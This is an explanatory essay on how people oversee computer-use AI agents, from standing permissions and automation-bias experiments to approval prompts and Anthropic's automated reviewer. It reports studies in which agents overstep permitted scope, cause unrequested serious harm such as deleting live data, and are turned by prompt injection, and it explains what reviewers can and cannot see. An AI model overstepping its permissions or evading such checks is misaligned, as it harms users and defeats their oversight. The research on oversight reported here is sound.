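The classic scales assume that one person works with one machine on one action at a time. Current agents don't fit any part of that assumption.

A standing permission covers actions that the person hasn't yet seen. When the bookkeeper chooses "Always allow" for her browser, she decides once, and the agent takes every later action there without asking for access again. Level 7 or above describes those later actions more accurately, because nobody considers them individually. Feng and colleagues would still call her an approver if some other action required her consent, so that role covers both a user who wants to approve every email and one who wants to be asked only about login screens. Users of OpenAI's workspace agents for organisations can require approval for particular steps, such as editing a spreadsheet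 or sending an email.

The limits of a standing permission matter at least as much as the level of autonomy within them. Constantin writes that OpenAI expects Wallet users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. If the bookkeeper let an agent pay suppliers up to $500 at a time, the agent would have to ask before paying Alder Print $1,840, but not before paying the same amount in four payments of $460. SAE's operational design domain is a useful model for such permissions. A permission can be described as full autonomy inside stated conditions and confirm-before-act outside them, if the conditions are written carefully enough.

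Agents also have to keep track of where a permission ends. OpenAI tested dots on simulated tasks whose circumstances changed midway, and the dots behaved correctly in all 17 cases where the test explicitly changed a permission. They had more trouble with longer sequences in which the permitted scope often changed without the user mentioning it, so that the dot had to infer the new limits from records and earlier decisions. Moderate oversteps, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, appeared in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% of those with ten. No sample involved a severe breach. Dots followed explicit changes better than implied ones, which is a reason to write down the limits of a standing permission.

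Approving a plan raises a different problem, because the person may approve it before the important facts are known. The bookkeeper could accept "find Alder Print's March invoice, then pay it" before anyone has read the amount or noticed that there are two invoices. She would be approving only the general course of action, and the agent would make the remaining choices. This arrangement resembles Endsley and Kaber's batch processing, in which the person selects the actions and the computer carries them out, except that the agent also drafts the plan and fills in the missing details. A plan that names the invoice number, the amount and the account leaves the agent little to decide, but someone has to gather those facts first.

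The agent may also need to change its plan when it meets an obstacle, and the earlier approval may not cover the new plan. Magentic-UI partly avoids this problem by asking separately about irreversible actions. On the grid, the plan belongs at the level where the person edits or approves it, and each choice the plan doesn't specify belongs at level 7 or above unless the agent asks again.

A user who runs several agents at once can watch each one less closely, even if their settings stay the same. Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, reported in September that users would soon be able to control several dots. If the bookkeeper ran five agents for forty minutes and divided her attention evenly, she could watch each for eight minutes. Each would work unobserved for the other thirty-two, even if it had a "stop" button and a live view of its screen. Agents that need her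 approval would wait for it, though their requests might arrive together. A level 6 veto is riskier, because two agents could announce actions at the same time and one could act while she was reading about the other.

Operator's watch mode paused whenever the user left the page, so a person with five email tasks in separate tabs would have had to work through them one at a time. That keeps the person supervising each task but removes most of the benefit of having five agents. When someone runs several agents, their placement on the grid should therefore include how many the person is following as well as what each agent may do.

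Automated reviewers are the hardest to place because Sheridan and Verplank's list includes only a person and a computer, with no level for one model approving another's actions. OpenAI's Auto-review, for example, examines certain commands that would run outside a restricted area of the computer. It blocks any it classifies as unsafe and instructs the acting model to avoid similar ones. As at level 5, these commands need approval before they run, but the approval doesn't come from a person. To the bookkeeper, an approved action looks like level 7 or above.

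Feng and colleagues come closer, because they define a user as whoever makes the initial request, whether human or AI. A dot that gives work to a subagent is therefore the subagent's user, and could be its approver. But Auto-review doesn't fit even this definition, since it approves or blocks work it didn't request.

The clearest solution is to treat the agent and its automated reviewer as one machine when rating the person's control, and to name the reviewer separately. An automated reviewer may stop more bad actions than a distracted person would, but that makes the combined machine more reliable without giving the person more control. The reviewer also can't replace everything the bookkeeper knows. She may remember paying Alder Print by cheque last week, but unless that payment is in the reviewer's input, a second payment of $1,840 can look legitimate.

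## Suggestion-only mode and why people follow wrong advice

In suggestion-only mode the bookkeeper makes the payment herself, so she can choose not to pay if she remembers last week's cheque. The argument for this mode is that a person who performs the action will attend to it and therefore catch the agent's errors.

In suggestion-only mode, the user performs the action by definition. This gives some protection, because an agent that can only advise can't send the money itself, even if planted text in an email has misled it. But experiments on whether acting makes people pay attention, and whether paying attention makes them catch errors, are mostly discouraging.

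### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as when the agent misreads $1,840 as $1,480 and the bookkeeper pays $1,480. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine didn't mention it, as when the bookkeeper overlooks a corrected invoice that the agent never opened.

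Complacency is checking an agent's work too little, while automation bias is giving its suggestions too much weight in a decision. Either can occur without the other. A complacent bookkeeper doesn't open the invoice, but she makes no mistake if the agent is right. A colleague who opens it, sees a total that differs from the agent's, and trusts the agent anyway has checked enough but still made a biased decision.

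In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on how people direct their attention. They also concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring the automation. Both problems affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice didn't cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

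### The flight-task experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a well-known test of automation bias in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the design. Eighty students each flew eight simulated trips of a little over eight minutes. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The students pressed every button themselves, so the aid worked in suggestion-only mode. The experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

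The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it didn't announce, compared with only 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

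The aid still helped overall, with students responding correctly to about 89 events in 100 when they had it and about 84 when they didn't. Of those 100 events, the aid handled 88 well, which led to about 11 more correct responses, and failed on 12, which led to about six fewer. If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on roughly one event in five. This estimate counts all mistakes as equally bad, which is reasonable for button presses but not for payments. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports the same pattern in an air traffic task, where people with an aid did better than unaided controllers when the aid was right and worse when it was wrong.

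On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith doesn't explain their errors. Responsibility seems to have mattered more, since those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Skitka suggested that people take mental shortcuts, put in less effort when they share a task, and treat computers as authorities. Some of this is sensible, because checking a machine that is right 94% of the time is usually wasted work.

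Trained pilots made similar mistakes. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The pilots knew of five other indicators that could confirm a fire, yet nearly all of them shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said such a message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

Skitka's group then tested several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Telling students that they had to verify didn't reliably help either. Teaching them specifically about the two kinds of error helped, but only with wrong instructions. These students followed an average of 2.6 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events.

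### Acting by hand and looking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested whether people do worse when the machine presses the buttons, a question the flight task leaves open. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system and repair its faults. One group of 14 received a diagnosis and a list of repairs to carry out by hand. For another group, the aid made the repairs itself once the operator confirmed them. A third group received only a diagnosis, and the last group had no aid.

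After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Seven of the 14 students who did the repairs by hand followed it, as did five of the 14 who only had to confirm and six of those who had only a diagnosis. Without an aid, one student in 14 got the same fault wrong. The differences between the aided groups could easily be due to chance, and the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit from acting by hand. But half of the students who did the repairs by hand still repaired the wrong fault, so carrying out the work did not make them reliably attentive.

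On the most complicated faults, students who made the repairs themselves completed more of the necessary checks than those who only confirmed, so acting may well make people look more, as expected. But looking more helps less than one would hope. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They had spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues compare this to "looking but not seeing". Similarly, a bookkeeper can have the invoice open beside the payment form and still not take in the total.

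Whether the advice recommends an action may also matter. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or tail. When the aid was wrong, it did less damage if it had only identified the problem than if it had also told the pilots what to do. By analogy, "the invoice total is $1,840" may be safer advice than "pay $1,840", though the life-support experiment found no such difference.

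### Wrong advice from language models

The aids in these experiments gave short, fixed messages. A language model can answer nearly anything fluently, including questions it should decline, and this seems to make people less willing to admit they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the model used in the experiments almost always got these wrong. Participants could always answer "I don't know". In the first experiment they did so 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it.

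In a later experiment, access to the model lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. Paying people ten cents for each right answer and deducting ten for each wrong one raised accuracy with the model to 17%, partly because they consulted it less. Showing the advice automatically had much the same effect on "I don't know" answers as showing it on request.

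Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model would get wrong, so their figures can't be used to predict how often an agent will mislead people. The drop in "I don't know" answers is the more worrying result for computer-use agents. When two invoices conflict, the bookkeeper's best response is to stop and phone Alder Print, but a confident message with an amount and an account number makes that call seem unnecessary.

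Showing AI advice in a richer display may lead people to accept more of it without helping them tell right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time and some participants saw it in a richer display than others. With the simplest display, people accepted 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With the richest, they accepted 77.4% of the correct advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice. Those rates imply overall accuracy of about 62% and 67%, both below the 75% that a participant would have reached by accepting every suggestion.

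### When a person and a machine do better together

People often do worse with an AI's advice than the AI would have done alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the analysis is largely about advice.

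People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

The average hides a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One of the studies shows both outcomes with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task:

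| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. People who can barely spot a fake review have no good way to tell when the AI has missed one.

The effect of combining people with AI also depended on the kind of task. Performance fell when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) but not when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

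Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same team's update, covers 420 papers on generative AI, which AI agents found and coded with only small human checks. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. This is a correlation, and the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of dividing the work, but it fits the results on relative skill. The bookkeeper probably knows better than the agent whether the firm still owes Alder Print, but the agent may well copy a long account number more accurately than she does. If she has to review everything the agent did, she will also be checking work that it may do better than she does.

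### Answering before seeing the advice

One type of remedy is the cognitive forcing function, a design feature meant to stop people from accepting advice automatically. The simplest kind makes people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. They can then compare the two, and are less likely to overlook a disagreement.

In two experiments, *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* found that an aid offset the harm done by time pressure only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. Even then, the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier work in which forcing functions reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in single decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three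 forcing methods failed, especially with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking and who may need the most help.

Answering first also does little to protect people from wrong advice if they have no strong reason to keep their initial answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model, before giving final answers. When nobody told participants whether they had been right, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, so people had evidently not learned which to trust. When they saw the correct answer after each discussion, the always-wrong model persuaded them 21% of the time and the always-right model 67%.

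The questions were hard. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% right with two options, so participants' own answers were often guesses. When participants were already very confident, models arguing for the truth had an advantage. A bookkeeper who knows her suppliers may therefore resist bad advice better than these participants did. But she is unlikely to get the quick feedback they got, because a payment to the wrong account may go unnoticed for weeks.

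Asking people to commit to their own answer first also has drawbacks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises research in which the forcing functions that best reduced overreliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. The time required can be a bigger problem than the frustration, because anyone who had to produce her own answer to a long task before seeing the agent's would have no use for the agent.

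For computer-use agents, the remedy makes most sense for a few important details that are quick to check. The bookkeeper could type the total and the last four digits of the account number straight from the invoice, and the software could compare them with the agent's figures and warn her of any mismatch, whether or not she was paying attention. This would take her under a minute. The check would catch a misread total but not a forged invoice, because she and the agent would both copy the same false details.

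### What the mode protects

In suggestion-only mode, the bookkeeper controls the pace. No money leaves the account until she sends it, so she can go to lunch or wait for Alder Print to return her call. She can also change the action, for example by paying half the invoice or using the firm's second account, without having to explain this to the agent.

When she makes the payment herself, she may also see information that the agent's message left out. The bank's site might list last week's cheque, or have a saved account number for Alder Print that differs from the one the agent gave her. She could notice an error this way, but she could also miss it. If she pastes in the agent's figures and presses submit, the mode has given her more typing without adding a check.

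It also gives her no control over what the agent looked for. The bank's payment page won't show a corrected invoice that the agent never opened.

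## Confirm-before-act mode and what people catch when asked to approve

When the bookkeeper only approves the payment, she no longer opens the bank's site herself, so she is less likely to come across last week's cheque. How well confirm-before-act mode protects her depends on the catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions or wrong results that a reviewer stops or notices.

A user might study a single unusual request closely. But an agent that asks about every click or command can send her dozens of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. Research on watchkeeping, rare targets and computer warnings suggests that she will catch fewer problems as the requests increase, though some of this research applies to approval prompts better than the rest.

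### Why repeated prompts should lose force

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna et al., 2025) defines vigilance as the ability to monitor surroundings and detect rare but critical events. It often declines during a long watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying this decline after the British air force asked him in 1943 why its radar operators were missing German submarines. In his test, people watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. The review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) notes that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be attentive had no effect.

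In Mackworth's test, people could not go back to a signal they had missed, whereas an approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. People who set their own pace may not lose vigilance at all. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 360 experts read the mammograms of 1.07 million women in the English screening programme. The experts found cancers at the same rate throughout sessions of up to 200 women without a 20-minute break. As a session went on, they also worked faster and recalled fewer healthy women for further tests. Declining vigilance is therefore a better objection to making users watch an agent live, as Operator's watch mode did, than to asking for their approval.

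The rarity of errors is a more serious problem, because people overlook rare things even when they can take as long as they like. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw in that period showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% in the session. The two settings differed in other ways, but the session affected no patients, which should have made the radiologists less careful, if anything.

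By the same logic, a person is less likely to catch each error a more accurate agent makes, but that agent may still be safer because it makes fewer errors. Suppose the bookkeeper reviews 1,000 prompts, 100 of which contain an error, and catches 88% of the errors, so that 12 get through. If a better agent makes only ten errors in 1,000 prompts and she catches 70% of them, three get through.

Many airports counter the effect by projecting images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes targets more common and gives screeners regular feedback. An agent's software could similarly insert a harmful request now and then, and block it if the user approved it. The user might then start refusing good requests. In one simulated cancer screening experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*,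 inserted targets raised the detection rate but almost tripled the false alarms.

People also habituate to warnings, responding less to ones they have seen before. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week field experiment in which people heeded permission warnings much less as the weeks went on. Among people who saw warnings that changed in appearance, adherence fell more slowly and was still high at the end, so some of the decline seems to come from warnings looking the same each time.

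Even so, people heed many of the warnings they see. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt observed more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. People continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about insecure connections, they continued past a third of Firefox's and about 70% of Chrome's. A browser shows these warnings only when it has detected a possible problem, so the warning is itself evidence of danger, unlike a prompt that appears before every command.

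### The 1,053-person study

Anthropic has directly tested what people catch when an agent repeatedly asks for approval. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask permission by default before running commands or changing files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why the company replaced that default with an automated reviewer, called auto mode, and describes an experiment comparing the two.

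Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in an environment built for the study, and their sessions included ordinary permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

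Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the reviewer alone, and raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The reviewer's rate didn't change with the length of the session. Either rarity or habituation would produce the decline in people, and the experiment can't separate them. Anthropic also doesn't report how it decided when the dangerous command would appear. If the timing wasn't random, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve things from the start.

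With so many testers, chance could have moved the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It is less certain that the result applies outside the study. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read each command than a developer with a live database would. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, using the kind of commands that product is meant to block. The company had a commercial reason to prefer the reviewer, since fewer interruptions let its agent work for longer.

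These doubts affect the exact figures more than the ranking. If developers working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop about 54%, still far below 89%. But the comparison covers only visibly dangerous commands. It doesn't show who would be better at noticing that an ordinary payment was going to the wrong supplier.

### Approvals in ordinary use

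Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click through out of habit, but the rate alone can't show that, because it also depends on how many prompts ask for something harmful. If one in ten did, approving 97% would be alarming, but if only one in 100 did, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to say no, at least when the question is what the agent should do next. But a developer may reject a sound plan because she prefers another method, has changed her mind or wants to add a detail, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean she found an error. A plan also gives her more to disagree with than a single command does.

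Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

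This comparison is weaker than the experiment. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have had different skills or done different work. The flagging could also distort the result. Suppose each mode produced ten seriously harmful sessions, and the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions but 420 automated ones, mostly for harmless reasons. The rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes had done equal harm. The figures do show that manual approval often failed to prevent serious harm, because people could have refused those actions.

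Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. These reports suggest that users may end up running a product with very frequent prompts under full autonomy, though they can't show how often damage happens.

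### What people catch in everyday tasks

Prompts about everyday matters may be easier to judge than typed commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions covering email, an airport trip and the paperwork afterwards. Eleven actions were necessary, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

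People who had to approve every action in Yan's study blocked 59.6% of the seven they should have refused, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The higher rate fits the research on rare targets, since actions to refuse were common here, at seven out of 18. But the prompts were also in plain language, the whole study took about 11 minutes, and the people and tasks were different, so each factor's contribution is unknown. Whether to refuse was also partly a matter of taste. Most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many users might welcome.

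A second group in the same study saw fewer prompts. A model allowed eight actions by itself and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. This group should therefore have refused most of its prompts, but it blocked those seven actions only 53.9% of the time. If people approve bad requests mainly because they are mixed in with many good ones, this group should have done better. Its members may have been judging whether an action seemed useful rather than whether they had asked for it.

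A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, and only about 40% of all overreaching actions were blocked. Yan can't say why they approved so many, and nobody's money or messages were at risk. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so users' sense of control is a poor guide to how well a permission system protects them.

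Sometimes the approval prompt doesn't contain the evidence a person would need to judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the bookkeeper's work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor the summary totals only. The agent copies the full invoice records into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains what the user wanted to keep private.

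The study had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful, with one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
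| The same facts, with the combined effect of the steps stated above the buttons | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with only 20 people per prompt, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and call it exploratory. In real use, far fewer than half of all requests are harmful, so catch rates would probably be lower. People also took about twice as long to answer the better prompts as the short description, which matters much more for a hundred clicks than for one payment.

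A better prompt for the bookkeeper might read, "Pay $1,840 to Alder Print, using the account number from an email received today, which differs from the one saved at the bank." She could judge the payment without opening anything, but she still wouldn't learn about an invoice the agent never found.

People can also have all the evidence available and not use it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent and decide when each result was ready to hand over. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants could read the code, run it and reread the requirements, and they knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, and in 79% of the cases they missed, they had rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

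An obvious failure by the agent made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Approval also depends on the prompt describing the action truthfully. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested 303 people with agents that an attacker had turned against them, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. In some scenarios, experts in the subject were more susceptible. The amount and payee in an approval prompt should therefore come from the software that makes the payment rather than from the agent's description of it, as in Hossain and colleagues' design.

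Little of this research involves agents that click through websites. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes closest. Its participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator, on web pages designed to manipulate them. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, overseeing an agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

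### How the automated reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode uses a second model, instead of a person, to approve actions. Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder, go ahead without review. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has set, but the system suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

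The reviewer judges everything else in two steps. First, the model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block anything doubtful. If it blocks the action, it examines the same information again, reasoning at length, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first step, so they avoid the slower second one.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't sway its decision. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, so instructions planted in them can't reach it. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

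This protection has a drawback that would matter a lot in office work. A reviewer that can't see the invoice can't detect that the agent has misread $1,840 as $1,480. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in coding. If the user never named a particular job, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up its name or made it up. Auto mode can check whether the user authorised a payment to Alder Print, but it can't check the figures against the invoice, as the bookkeeper could.

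When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent learns why and usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user directly. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, so the level of automation changes partway through the task. The reviewer has already blocked several actions by then, so the user has more reason than usual to read the requests.

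The second step reduces needless blocks but lets more unwanted actions through. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the first step alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the full process blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, the first step missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat "get this invoice paid today" as permission to raise the bank's daily limit.

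Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer, and the share of artificial attacks it missed in tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Yan notes that other researchers have also found that automated reviewers miss some actions that go beyond what the user allowed.

The missed cases matter most to people who already check carefully. In the same engineering article, Anthropic says that auto mode is a large improvement for people who have switched off permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who approve every action carefully. The 1,053-person study suggests that few people stay that careful through a long session.

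### Planted instructions in browser tasks

Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to measure how often prompt injection succeeded against coding agents, including when they operated a browser through screenshots. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each on the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available in July 2026. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

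| Agent | Automated reviewer | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code (latest models, average) | None | 0.09% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | None | 19.03% |

Auto mode resisted attacks in both browser and text-based tasks, while attacks on OpenAI's models succeeded more often in the browser. But Anthropic's models resisted nearly every attack even without a reviewer, so auto mode's result is mostly evidence about the models. The Codex results are better evidence of what a reviewer can add, since Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds. None of the four arrangements had a person approving actions, so the test can't show whether people would have stopped more attacks or fewer.

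The agents also ran without the safeguards built into either company's own browser extension, and OpenAI updated Auto-review soon after the test. In a post on *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the 1,053-person study, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results.

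### Beyond coding

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company says it used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen the reviewer across its products, but the published figures cover only Claude Code and may not carry over to office work. Software developers can often undo a bad change by restoring an earlier version of a file, but the bookkeeper can't undo a bank transfer that way. The approval prompts she sees are also easier to understand than typed commands, and she knows things about her suppliers that the reviewer doesn't.

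Even committed users of auto mode keep some decisions for themselves. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three of Anthropic's customers. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking actions by hand when he works on live systems. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews anything the agent writes about other people's code before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages, because he doesn't want the agent communicating with other people for him. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product. The exceptions are all actions that affect other people or are hard to reverse. The payment to Alder Print meets both conditions, so under the same policy the bookkeeper would still have to approve it, but not the dozens of clicks leading up to it.

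## Full autonomy and out-of-the-loop error

Under full autonomy, the bookkeeper learns about the payment to Alder Print only after the agent has made it. If the amount is wrong, she has to find the mistake in work she neither did nor watched. Human factors researchers call a person in this position "out of the loop". An out-of-the-loop error is a failure to notice or repair a machine's mistake because the person was not doing or following the work.

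Researchers have looked for out-of-the-loop errors mainly in aircraft, industrial control rooms and laboratory simulations. They broadly agree that automation helps people while it works, but disagree about how much it harms them when it fails and whether it harms experienced operators at all.

### From less involvement to worse recovery

Kaber and Endsley describe how the problem builds up in steps for operators of plants and aircraft. It starts when a machine takes over work that kept a person informed. A bookkeeper who pays an invoice by hand opens the mailbox, sees what else the supplier has sent and reads the total before she types it. If an agent pays the invoice, she skips all of that, including the parts nobody thought of as checking.

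Her situation awareness declines next. She may not know that Alder Print sent two invoices, or she may know about both but not realise that the second replaces the first. Or she may understand the invoices but not foresee that paying today will leave too little in the account for Friday's wages.

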